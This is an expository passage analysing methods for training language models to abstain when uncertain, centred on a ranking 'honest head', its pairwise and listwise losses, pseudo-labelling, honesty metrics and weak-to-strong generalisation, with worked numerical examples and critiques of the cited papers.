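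They also compared heads with two to five layers for Llama. Their honesty score runs from 0 to 100 and combines admitting ignorance when appropriate with answering when possible. Three layers scored highest on two of the three question sets and practically tied for first on the third. They suggest that two layers extract too little from the hidden state and that heads with more than three overfit. The differences were small, at most 2.7 points between the best and worst depths on any set. The scores also measure the head only indirectly, because they come from testing the language model after it had trained on the head's choices.

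### Why predicting the grades is a poor fit

The most direct way to train the head would be regression on the grades, a pointwise method. Xie and colleagues reject it because the mapping from hidden states to grades is often inaccurate. A small example shows how such inaccuracies can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a model that knows the capital of Myanmar produces four candidates:

| Candidate | Grade | Scores from head A | Scores from head B |
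|---|---|---|---|
| "Naypyidaw" | 3 | 1.4 | 6 |
| "I am not sure" | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| "Yangon" | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "Mandalay" | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The usual regression loss, the sum of squared differences between scores and grades, is 2.81 for head A and 36 for head B, so regression strongly favours head A. But head A picks the abstention, while head B picks the correct answer. Head B's scores are all 3 points too high, which doesn't change how it ranks the answers.

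Regression also requires the head to estimate whether the model can answer each question correctly, because an abstention gets a 2 on some questions and a 1 on others depending on this. Choosing within one set doesn't require that estimate, since the head only has to score an abstention below a correct answer and above a wrong one.

The pairwise and listwise losses depend only on the differences between a set's scores, and in this example both favour head B.

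### The pairwise loss

For two candidates i and j, the pairwise method turns the difference between their scores into a probability that i is the more honest:

P(i above j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all pairs in which i has the higher grade:

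pairwise loss = Σ −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), over pairs with vᵢ > vⱼ

Here v is the honesty value. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes the same loss in RankNet, a method for ranking web pages.

Suppose that early in training the head scores the four Myanmar candidates 0, 1, 2 and 0, in the order of the table above, so that "Yangon" comes first. Five pairs have different grades:

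| Higher grade | Lower grade | Score difference | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Naypyidaw" | "I am not sure" | −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| "Naypyidaw" | "Yangon" | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| "Naypyidaw" | "Mandalay" | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| "I am not sure" | "Yangon" | −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| "I am not sure" | "Mandalay" | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| **Total** | | | **5.76** | |

The last column gives σ(sⱼ − sᵢ), which is how strongly each pair pushes its two scores apart. The better candidate's score goes up by this amount times the step size, and the worse candidate's score goes down by the same amount. The push is strongest for pairs in the wrong order and weakens as the better candidate's score pulls further ahead. "Naypyidaw" and "Mandalay" have equal scores, but their pair still adds log 2, or 0.693, to the loss, so training separates them.

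The sixth possible pair, "Yangon" and "Mandalay", is missing because both answers are graded 0. The pairwise loss has no term for tied grades, even though the head scores these two answers 2 points apart. If all four answers were wrong, the set would add nothing to the loss, so the head would learn nothing from it.

This loss suits selection because the correct answer has to outscore every other candidate, and the loss has a term for each of those comparisons. But it gives equal weight to comparisons between the other candidates. Once "Naypyidaw" ranks first, the order of "I am not sure" and "Mandalay" makes no difference to the user, yet that pair still contributes to the loss.

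Burges gives an example in which reducing the number of wrongly ordered pairs makes the top result worse. A ranker puts one relevant web page at the top of a list and the only other relevant page below 13 irrelevant ones, so 13 pairs are in the wrong order. If the first relevant page drops three places and the second rises five, that number falls to 11. But the top result is now irrelevant, so a system that shows only one answer would go from a right answer to a wrong one.

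### The listwise loss

The listwise loss that Xie and colleagues use treats the scores of a whole set as shares of a single total. The softmax function turns the grades into target shares a and the scores into predicted shares p:

aᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)  and  pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The loss is the cross-entropy between them, which is lowest when they match:

listwise loss = −Σ aᵢ log pᵢ

Cao and colleagues introduced such shares to ranking and called each one a "top one probability", since it can be read as the chance that an item comes first. A loss based on this chance suits a system that shows only one answer.

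For the grades 3, 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 24.80. Dividing each by the total gives the target shares 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The scores 0, 1, 2 and 0 give the predicted shares 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08. The loss is 2.30, and the lowest possible value for these grades is 0.67.

The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as a score rises, is simply the predicted share minus the target share, pᵢ − aᵢ. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, so a negative gradient raises the score. The next table compares it with the pairwise gradient, which adds up the pushes from the five pairs:

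| Candidate | Target share | Predicted share | Listwise gradient | Pairwise gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Naypyidaw" | 0.81 | 0.08 | −0.73 | −2.11 |
| "I am not sure" | 0.11 | 0.22 | +0.11 | −0.27 |
| "Yangon" | 0.04 | 0.61 | +0.57 | +1.61 |
| "Mandalay" | 0.04 | 0.08 | +0.04 | +0.77 |

Both losses raise "Naypyidaw" the most and lower "Yangon" the most. If training adjusted each score directly, two listwise steps of size 1 would put "Naypyidaw" first, at 1.32 against 1.04 for "Yangon". But training adjusts the head's weights, so each update also changes its scores for every other question.

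The pairwise loss raises the abstention's score slightly, because the effects of its pairs with "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon" cancel out and its pair with "Mandalay" pushes it up. The listwise loss lowers the score because the abstention's predicted share is twice its target.

Suppose the same four answers belonged to an unknown question, so that the abstention had a grade of 2. The pairwise loss would still be 5.76, with the same gradient, because the order of the grades hasn't changed. The listwise target for the abstention would rise from 0.11 to 0.25, and training would now raise its score slightly. The 10% cut-off between known and unknown questions can therefore affect a pairwise head only indirectly, for example through the choice of layer, which depends on the honesty values of the answers the head picks.

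The listwise loss also handles ties differently. If all four answers are wrong, each has a target share of 0.25, and the loss pulls their scores together. A listwise head therefore learns not to favour any of the bad answers, even when the set has no good one.

### Gaps set by the grades

The listwise loss is lowest when the differences between scores equal the differences between grades. Head B in the regression example meets this condition exactly, despite its poor squared error. The pairwise loss has no minimum, because raising the better candidate's score relative to the worse one's always lowers it further.

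The listwise cross-entropy loss can penalise a correct ranking for being too confident, which Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008) regard as a weakness in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*. For example, in a set with only an abstention of grade 1 and a wrong answer of grade 0, the loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the abstention scores 1 point higher. The loss is 1.09 if the abstention leads by 4 points, but only 0.84 if the wrong answer leads by half a point. On this set, the loss would therefore favour a head that narrowly picks the wrong answer over one that picks the abstention by 4 points.

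The choice of spacing between grades therefore matters for a listwise head. Each additional grade point multiplies a candidate's target share by about 2.7 relative to the others, so a correct answer gets about 20 times the share of a wrong one. If Xie and colleagues had used grades of 6, 4, 2 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the target for "Naypyidaw" would have been 0.98 instead of 0.81, but the pairwise loss would have stayed the same.

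*An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the best theoretical support for the listwise loss, but it covers only labels of 0 and 1. Suppose a set has one good answer, with a predicted share of p. Every candidate that outscores it has a larger share, and the shares add up to 1, so the good answer's rank can't be worse than 1/p. The loss here is −log p, so a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that p is above one half and the good answer must come first.

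The researchers prove a general version of this bound and note that it fails for graded labels, which include honesty values. They also compute the target differently, dividing each label by the sum of the labels. Grades of 3, 1, 0 and 0 would give targets of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the wrong answers would get no share. Xie and colleagues cite this paper for their loss, but the paper's guarantee doesn't apply to the honest head.

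### What changes as the candidate set grows

Ten candidates form up to 45 pairs, and 100 candidates form up to 4,950. Xie and colleagues say they added a listwise loss because of this growth, since it needs only one term per candidate.

The saving is smaller than these numbers suggest. Burges explains that RankNet at first updated its network after every pair, so training time grew almost with the square of the list's length. A later version added up all the adjustments to each item's score before making a single update, which made training time close to proportional to the length. With the honest head, either loss requires one pass through a small network for each candidate. The thousands of subtractions the pairwise loss adds are trivial compared with generating 100 answers with an 8-billion-parameter language model.

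A larger set also changes how much each question counts in training. If one answer is correct, the rest are wrong, and all scores are equal, the upward push on the correct answer under the pairwise loss is 1.5 with four candidates and 49.5 with 100. Under the listwise loss, the push falls from 0.62 to 0.16.

The total pairwise loss also depends on the mix of grades. Ten candidates split evenly between correct and wrong answers contribute 25 terms, while ten with only one correct answer contribute nine. Questions that the model gets right about half the time therefore count more than those where a good answer is rare. Yet a ranker could improve most on the default answer in those rare cases. Dividing each question's loss by its number of pairs would reduce this imbalance, but the paper's formula does not do this.

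The listwise loss limits how much any one question can contribute, but wrong answers can dilute its target. With one correct answer among 100 candidates, the correct answer's target share is only 0.17, and the 99 wrong answers share the other 0.83. A head that matched this target would still choose correctly, since no wrong answer has a share above 0.01, but much of the training signal would go into keeping the wrong answers' scores equal. Doubling the grades would raise the correct answer's target to 0.80. Xie and colleagues don't test other spacings, and they acknowledge that they did not explore variants of the listwise loss extensively.

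## The honest head as selector and as teacher

Xie and colleagues use the trained head's score in two ways. One is to choose which candidate answer a user sees. The other is to choose answers to unlabelled questions and then train the language model on those answers. They call the whole procedure WHAT, short for Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment.

### Mixing the head's score with the model's probability

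The head may have picked up biases from its small set of labelled questions, so Xie and colleagues don't rely on it alone. They combine its score with the language model's own probability for each candidate:

z = (1 − β) · softmax(log-likelihood) + β · softmax(honesty score)

An answer's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Softmax turns both sets of numbers into shares that add up to 1, as it does in the listwise loss. For the log-likelihoods, the exponential undoes the logarithm, so a candidate's share is its probability divided by the total probability of all the candidates. The weight β, between 0 and 1, controls how much the head counts.

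An example in the paper has four candidates. The last two columns show the combined score for two possible values of β:

| Candidate | Model's share | Head's share | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Output 2 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Output 3 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Output 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With β = 0.2 the system returns Output 1, the model's favourite. Output 2, the head's favourite, wins once β passes about 0.31.

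A confident error is harder to overturn. On the Volvo B58 question in *Inside-Out*, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. If the other two answers in a set of four were wrong and very improbable, "BMW" would have about 0.98 of the set's total probability. A head that matched its listwise targets perfectly would give "Volvo" 0.87 and each wrong answer 0.04. Even with that head, "BMW" would win at β = 0.5, and "Volvo" would win only if β were above about 0.54. Using the model's probability therefore protects against the head's mistakes but also keeps some of the model's own.

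Xie and colleagues chose β by trial and error on a validation set and don't report the value they settled on.

### From picks to pseudo-labels

The experiments use three sets of questions. PopQA contains questions about people, places and works, generated from Wikidata with templates. SQuAD is a reading-comprehension set, but Xie and colleagues removed its passages, so the model had to answer from memory. Some of its questions probably make little sense without the passage. Non-AmbigQA contains questions with one clear meaning, taken from a larger collection.

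The researchers kept the answers to 2,000 training questions in each dataset and removed them from the rest to imitate unlabelled data. This left 10,868 unlabelled questions for PopQA, 5,000 for SQuAD and 2,792 for Non-AmbigQA.

For each of these questions, the fine-tuned model generated a set of candidates, and the one with the highest combined score became the pseudo-label. The researchers then trained the model on the questions and pseudo-labels in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of each chosen answer. To save computation, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

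Every question gets a pseudo-label, even when all its candidate answers are wrong. The training step also ignores the winner's margin, so an answer that beat its rivals by 0.01 counts as much as one that won by 0.5.

The researchers had the answers they removed, so they could have checked how many pseudo-labels were correct. They don't report this figure or how often the head ranked the most honest candidate first. The evidence that the labels were good is indirect and comes from how the model behaved after training on them.

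### Prudence, over-conservativeness and the honesty score

Xie and colleagues measure that behaviour with three scores from Yang and colleagues. Prudence is the percentage of unknown questions on which the model abstains, so higher is better. Over-conservativeness is the percentage of known questions on which it abstains, so lower is better. The honesty score combines them:

honesty = (prudence + 100 − over-conservativeness) / 2

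Xie and colleagues describe the honesty score as the mean of prudence and over-conservativeness, but the scores in their table are the mean of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness. After WHAT with a listwise head, Llama has a prudence of 60.23 and an over-conservativeness of 15.25 on PopQA. Its honesty score in the table is 72.49, which equals (60.23 + 84.75) / 2. The mean of 60.23 and 15.25 would be 37.74.

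A model that always abstains scores 100 on both components and 50 on honesty. A model that never abstains also scores 50 on honesty, as does one that abstains on a random third of questions. A model scores above 50 only if it abstains more often on unknown questions than on known ones. With only a prompt that allowed it to say it wasn't sure, Llama scored 47.80 on PopQA, slightly worse than chance, because it abstained on 8.13% of known questions and only 3.73% of unknown ones.

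The honesty score also doesn't fall when a model wrongly answers a question it answered correctly before the honesty training. Yang and colleagues treat such a question as known, but the wrong answer doesn't raise over-conservativeness because the model didn't abstain. They regard the error as a loss of ability, not of honesty, and measure it separately with accuracy.

### What selection and fine-tuning each added

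On PopQA, Llama scored 67.31 after fine-tuning on the labelled questions alone. Using the head to choose among this model's candidates raised the score to 70.83, and fine-tuning on the head's choices as pseudo-labels raised it to 72.49. The paper reports relative gains of 5.2% and 2.3% for these steps, which are 3.52 and 1.66 points.

The same comparison is available for two models on all three sets:

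| Honesty score | Labelled data only | Head selects | Trained on picks | Selection's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 67.31 | 70.83 | 72.49 | 68% |
| Llama, SQuAD | 57.81 | 61.31 | 62.34 | 77% |
| Llama, Non-AmbigQA | 59.47 | 61.72 | 62.89 | 66% |
| Mistral, PopQA | 72.31 | 76.47 | 78.31 | 69% |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 59.87 | 63.89 | 65.02 | 78% |
| Mistral, Non-AmbigQA | 58.89 | 62.01 | 63.81 | 63% |

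The paper's chart labels the second model "Gemma", but the first and last values for each set match Mistral's in the main table. The label is almost certainly a mistake, which would mean the paper has no selection-only results for Gemma. Gemma's final scores are 79.18, 67.89 and 67.21, which are 4.5 to 6.5 points higher than with fine-tuning on the labelled data.

Selection accounts for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the improvement. It also takes more computation to answer users this way, because the model has to write several candidate answers each time. A model that has learned from the head's choices could answer directly, but Xie and colleagues don't make clear whether their final model did so in the tests or the head selected again.

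WHAT with a listwise head also scored 2.3 to 7.2 points higher than direct preference optimization (DPO) across the three models and three sets. DPO trains a model to raise the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. Its pairs came from the same labelled questions that WHAT used, but only WHAT also trained on the unlabelled questions, so the comparison somewhat favours WHAT.

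Each score appears to come from a single run, and the paper gives no error estimates. For Llama, the choice of test questions alone would give the honesty scores standard errors of about 1.2 points on PopQA (1,399 questions), 0.7 on SQuAD (3,000) and 1.8 on Non-AmbigQA (533). The gains from the second step are between 1.0 and 1.8 points, so none is convincing by itself. All six are positive, which makes a real effect more likely, but a second training run could change any of them.

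The paper also lacks an oracle baseline. The head's score of 70.83 on Llama's PopQA candidates captured most of the headroom if perfect selection would have scored 72, but about 16% if it would have scored 90. The probe in *Inside-Out* captured about 11% of its headroom, but that experiment gave credit only for correct answers, and abstentions are usually much easier to find in a candidate set than rare facts.

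### How much of the gain is more abstention

Xie and colleagues report accuracy and a second measure, harmlessness, which is the share of answers that are either correct or uncertain. The difference between the two is the share of abstentions, provided that no answer counts as both. For Llama, this gives:

| Share of all questions (%) | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, prompt only | 22.5 | 4.8 | 72.7 |
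| PopQA, labelled data only | 24.5 | 38.0 | 37.5 |
| PopQA, WHAT | 27.3 | 47.8 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD, prompt only | 19.6 | 4.5 | 75.9 |
| SQuAD, labelled data only | 19.1 | 23.5 | 57.4 |
| SQuAD, WHAT | 18.3 | 25.0 | 56.7 |

On PopQA, the share of wrong answers was 12.6 points lower with WHAT than with ordinary fine-tuning. The share of abstentions was 9.8 points higher and that of correct answers 2.8 points higher, so more abstention accounts for a little over three quarters of the reduction in wrong answers.

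Most of the new abstentions were on the right questions. If k is the share of known questions in the test set, the overall rate of abstention is

abstentions = (1 − k) · prudence + k · over-conservativeness

Before WHAT, abstentions were 38.0%, prudence was 47.63 and over-conservativeness was 13.01, which gives a k of about 28%. The figures after WHAT give the same k. The model therefore became more cautious mainly on unknown questions. Per 100 questions, it abstained on about nine more unknown questions and fewer than one more known question.

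The result on SQuAD is less useful to a user. The same calculation gives a k of about 36%. Per 100 questions, Llama abstained on three more unknown questions and one or two fewer known ones, and its honesty score rose by 4.53 points. But the share of wrong answers fell by less than one point, and accuracy also fell slightly. Since accuracy fell, the model must have answered some of the known questions it used to decline wrongly, or lost correct answers elsewhere. The honesty score gives full credit for attempting a known question, even if the answer is wrong.

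Compared with prompting, WHAT with a listwise head raised accuracy on PopQA for all three models and lowered it by 1.3 to 3.4 points on the other two question sets. In five of the six combinations of model and question set where accuracy fell, most of the loss occurred during the first fine-tuning, before the head had any influence. The exception was Llama on SQuAD, where accuracy fell from 19.59% to 18.32%, with 0.8 points of the drop coming after that fine-tuning. On these two sets, WHAT's final accuracy was within about one point of its accuracy after the first fine-tuning, and sometimes higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that the losses come from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model had already learned, and from more cautious answering. They attribute the improvement on PopQA to the models following the prompt's instructions better.

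Abstention also explains why the head has to be combined with the model's probability. Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure for Llama on PopQA with different values of β. At β = 0, the pseudo-label is simply the most probable candidate, and training on these labels improved honesty only slightly, so additional training on the model's own answers doesn't produce the full gain without the head. At β = 1, where the head alone determines the pseudo-label, over-conservativeness rose substantially and the honesty score fell.

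The researchers attribute this to unintended biases the head learned from its training data. The grades may also contribute, because when the head can't distinguish the correct name from several others, choosing any of them risks a grade of 0, while an abstention always gets at least a 1. The model's own probability can counteract this caution when it is much higher for one answer than for the rest, whether or not that answer is correct.

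### Weak teachers and stronger students

Xie and colleagues explain the gain from fine-tuning as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a model learns from a weaker one and outperforms it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023).

They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This weak supervisor then labelled new questions, mistakes included, and a larger model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

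PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. When a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 on standard language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to ranking answers by honesty.

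Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained student already has most of the relevant knowledge and needs the supervisor's labels mainly to learn which task to perform. The student could also learn to imitate the supervisor, including its errors, and they found signs of this. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. The accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data.

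To discourage imitation, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term slightly reduced performance when the two models were closer in size. The model's probability in Xie and colleagues' combined score serves a similar purpose earlier, when the system chooses the label.

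In the PGR formula, the supervisor's score would be what the honest head achieves by selection, 70.83 for Llama on PopQA, and the student's score would be 72.49. The ceiling would be the score after training on correct labels for the same 10,868 questions, including abstentions where appropriate. Xie and colleagues had the answers but don't report such a run. A ceiling of 75 would give a PGR of about 40%, and a ceiling of 85 would give about 12%.

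### Errors that average out and errors that students copy

Whether a student improves on its teacher depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher marks proposed capital cities as right or wrong, and 20% of its marks are wrong at random, so nothing about a question predicts which ones. With enough examples, the rule that best fits the marks is still the correct one, so the student can be more accurate than its teacher.

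Now suppose the teacher always approves a country's largest city as its capital. It is often right, because many capitals are also the largest city, but it makes the same mistake for Myanmar, Australia and Turkey. The rule "approve the largest city" fits the teacher's labels better than the truth does. A student that can identify the largest cities can learn this rule, and more data of the same kind only reinforces the rule.

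Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error on science questions. They trained a simple classifier, the supervisor, on only some of the internal features that a language model computed for each question. The student was the same kind of classifier but used all the features, so it could reproduce everything the supervisor did. It improved very little on the supervisor and copied many of its errors. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

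In a third test, the researchers added random errors to the labels of one such supervisor. The student performed about as well as the supervisor had without the added errors, removing those errors but keeping the supervisor's own mistakes.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of this for students that learn linearly from fixed features. For the basic case, the student's squared error has two parts:

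student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but a student has an error of 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other. The supervisors' accuracy therefore doesn't determine how useful they are as teachers. The theory also implies that if a student can represent a supervisor's labels exactly, it reproduces them without improving on them.

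However, the student doesn't always copy the teacher's systematic errors. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, analysed another simplified model, in which a teacher's error consists of bias, which is systematic, and variance, which depends on the training sample. They found conditions under which the student's error falls faster with more data than the teacher's, even when the teacher's error is mostly bias. Whether the student reproduces the bias depends on its features and training method.

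The length of the student's training also matters. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, proved for a small neural network that, with abundant data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training goes on too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses bounds on the student's error to argue similarly against training too long, and adds that the teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated. Xie and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning for two passes through the data but don't report how honesty changed during training.

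Averaging is also limited when the labels are facts. A correct pseudo-label for the author of one novel doesn't help the student learn the author of another, so it can't cancel a wrong one. But the decision to answer or abstain follows a pattern across thousands of questions, so if the head wrongly picks an abstention for a few familiar subjects at random, the other examples can outweigh those mistakes. The student is therefore more likely to improve on the head in deciding when to abstain than in getting facts right. The results for Llama fit this, since its abstentions changed more than its accuracy on PopQA and were better placed on SQuAD.

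### A teacher that reads the student's own hidden states

The honest head is weak in that it has very few parameters and was trained on only 2,000 questions. But it takes the student's hidden states as input and chooses among the student's answers, whereas the supervisors in the main experiments of Burns and colleagues were separate, less knowledgeable models. It resembles the supervisor that used some of the student's features, which is the case where the student gained least.

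*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports related results for 12 pairs of separate models, each with a weak supervisor of 1 to 3 billion parameters and a student of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 tasks. The more a student's errors resembled its supervisor's before training, the less the student gained from it (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. A head that depends on the student's representation of a question probably shares many of the student's blind spots. If the student internally associates the B58 only with BMW, the head has little basis for preferring "Volvo".

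The head has two advantages over the student. It learned from graded answers, so it contains some outside information about which internal patterns go with errors. It also reads each answer after the model has finished writing it, whereas the student has only the question when it starts its answer. The student may be unable to reproduce some of the head's mistakes because it lacks the relevant hidden state at that point. By Li and Cai's reasoning, it could filter those mistakes out, but their theory doesn't cover a head with several layers or a language model whose internal features change during training.

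Fine-tuning can also improve on selection without correcting any of the head's errors. The head can choose an abstention only if the candidate set contains one. After training on many abstentions, the model can answer "I am not sure" to a new question on which all its candidates would previously have been confident guesses. The fine-tuned model then does better because it generates better answers, and the head's ranking may be no better than before. Xie and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations, but the researchers could test them by counting how often the fine-tuned model abstains on questions whose original candidate set contained no abstention.

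The closest independent test is *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026). It also trains a small network on a language model's hidden state at the last token of an answer, but the network predicts whether a single answer is correct. The paper uses these predictions to filter questions instead of ranking candidates. The teacher answers every question once, and the student trains only on the answers that the network rates most likely to be correct.

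Most of their students were larger than the teacher, but in a few cases the teacher and the student started as the same model. The table shows two of these cases, with average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Accuracy (%) | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Trained on randomly chosen answers of its own | 49.0 | 59.2 |
| Trained on its most trusted answers | 50.5 | 61.6 |
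| Trained on correct labels | 49.6 | 61.9 |

A model can therefore learn from a network that reads its hidden states. However, most of the improvement came from training the model on its own unfiltered answers, probably because this taught it the format of the task. The filter added 1.5 points for one model and 2.4 for the other, bringing both close to the result with correct labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report the accuracy of their training labels, a measurement that is missing for the honest head. With Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, 98% of the trusted answers to the multiple-choice questions were correct. With a different teacher, on a set of difficult mathematics problems, 69% were correct.

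The figure can be this high because the filter can leave out questions. The honest head has to supply a pseudo-label for all 10,868 PopQA questions, including those where every candidate is bad. Xie and colleagues could add a similar filter, but the head's scores wouldn't be a reliable basis for it because its training compares only answers to the same question. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their network with a pointwise loss on answers marked correct or incorrect, which makes its scores comparable across questions.

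## When "I don't know" should rank first

Uzunoğlu and colleagues could leave hard questions out of their training set, but a user who asks a hard question still needs a reply. That reply can be "I don't know", which a ranker can treat as one more candidate. The ranker learns from its training labels when to place "I don't know" above or below answers that may be right.

### A reward model that made the answers worse

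*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* tests this idea directly on Pythia-12b, an open model whose developers published its pretraining data. The researchers first fine-tuned Pythia to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". They then sampled ten answers to each training question and paired better replies with worse ones. They counted a question as answerable if they found the fact in Pythia's pretraining data. A correct answer ranked above "I don't know" for answerable questions, and "I don't know" ranked above a wrong answer for the rest.

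They trained a reward model on these pairs, starting from the fine-tuned Pythia, and used it to choose the highest-scoring of ten sampled answers to each test question.

In the table below, precision is the share of attempted questions that the system answered correctly, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it answered correctly. F1 combines the two. The number of abstentions can be calculated from precision, recall and the size of the test set, which has 10,672 answerable and 594 unanswerable questions.

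| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 30.3 | 31.3 | 30.8 | about 220 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 40.3 | 39.8 | about 310 |
| Best of ten | 21.2 | 22.2 | 21.7 | about 110 |
| DPO | 39.0 | 41.2 | 40.1 | fewer than 10 |
| R-Tuning | 39.1 | 41.2 | 40.1 | about 10 |
| RETAIN | 62.8 | 54.9 | 58.6 | about 1,950 |

R-Tuning trains the model to label its answer as sure or unsure. RETAIN, the paper's own method, searches the pretraining data for relevant documents. It abstains if a classifier finds none sufficient to answer the question, and otherwise answers with a document in the prompt. The other methods don't retrieve documents, so RETAIN's lead is weak evidence about ranking. RETAIN also abstained on at least 1,350 answerable questions.

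Best-of-ten selection reduced the number of correct answers from about 4,300 to about 2,370. F1 was between 21.7 and 22.8 for all three random seeds, so an unlucky training run doesn't explain the drop. The researchers attribute it to the fine-tuned model. Both the candidates and the reward model came from that model, so its errors affected both.

Another possible reason is that none of the training pairs compares a correct answer with a wrong one. A reward model could get every pair right by looking only at the question, giving "I don't know" a score of 0, every answer to an answerable question a 1, and every answer to an unanswerable question a −1. Choosing by these scores amounts to choosing at random among the sampled answers, which did much worse than greedy decoding in *Inside-Out*.

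The DPO result fits this explanation. DPO used the same pairs but didn't choose among samples, and its accuracy didn't drop. It also almost never abstained. The training set had 36,020 answerable questions and only 1,770 unanswerable ones, so most pairs probably taught the model that answering is better than saying "I don't know".

### Two views of what a model knows

The baseline comes from *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024). They built the same kinds of pairs for Llama-2-7b-chat, but counted a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were correct. They counted a reply as truthful if it was a correct answer or an abstention on an unknown question. On TriviaQA, the source of the Pythia questions, best-of-ten selection gave a truthful reply 78.96% of the time, compared with 74.75% for fine-tuning and 77.89% for DPO. On a second set,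 Natural Questions, it scored about two points below fine-tuning.

The missing comparison matters less under the stricter definition. If all ten samples are correct, the reward model can pick any of them. If any are wrong, the question is unknown and abstaining counts as truthful. A reward model that used only the question would therefore still do well. Abstentions were also easier to find, since the fine-tuned Llama abstained on about 65% of test questions, compared with less than 3% for the fine-tuned Pythia. The two language models differ in other ways, so the definition may explain only part of the contrast.

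*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* criticises the strict rule for treating inconsistency as ignorance. It reports that 94.7% of the questions the rule calls unanswerable are answerable by the paper's own definition, but the same percentage of all questions in its test set are too. If the first figure also comes from the test set, the questions the rule calls unknown are as likely as any others to have their answers in the pretraining data. This would happen if Pythia rarely answered a question correctly all ten times, because the rule would then call nearly every question unknown.

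The search of the pretraining data also makes mistakes. For each question, the researchers checked up to 100 documents that contained both the answer and the question's keywords. If none was relevant, they checked the ten passages closest in meaning to the question. Another language model judged relevance, and a single false "yes" from it was enough for a question to count as answerable. The model agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

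Yang and colleagues reject defining a model's knowledge by its pretraining data for two reasons. Most developers don't disclose that data, and even a model that has fitted its data perfectly can't always use what it learned. They therefore judge a model by its answers, which suits a ranker because it chooses among those answers. The pretraining definition is more useful for finding out why a model failed, because a fact missing from the data needs a different remedy from one the model can't recall.

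The choice of definition changes the training labels. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in two samples out of ten:

| Definition of "known" | Status | Resulting labels |
|---|---|---|
| All ten correct (Cheng and colleagues) | unknown | "I don't know" above the eight wrong answers |
| More than 10% correct (Xie and colleagues) | known | correct answers 3, "I don't know" 1, wrong answers 0 |
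| Fact found in the pretraining data | answerable | the two correct answers above "I don't know" |
| Fact not found there | unanswerable | "I don't know" above the eight wrong answers |

Only the grades from Xie and colleagues rank correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" in a single order. The other labels leave out either the correct answers or the wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues also tested a method that makes one training example from each sample, rather than reaching a single verdict on the question. This question would give two examples with a correct answer and eight with "I don't know". On TriviaQA, the method raised the honesty score of a larger Llama-2 model to 75.91, compared with 68.88 for a 10% cut-off, but accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

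### The threshold that grades imply

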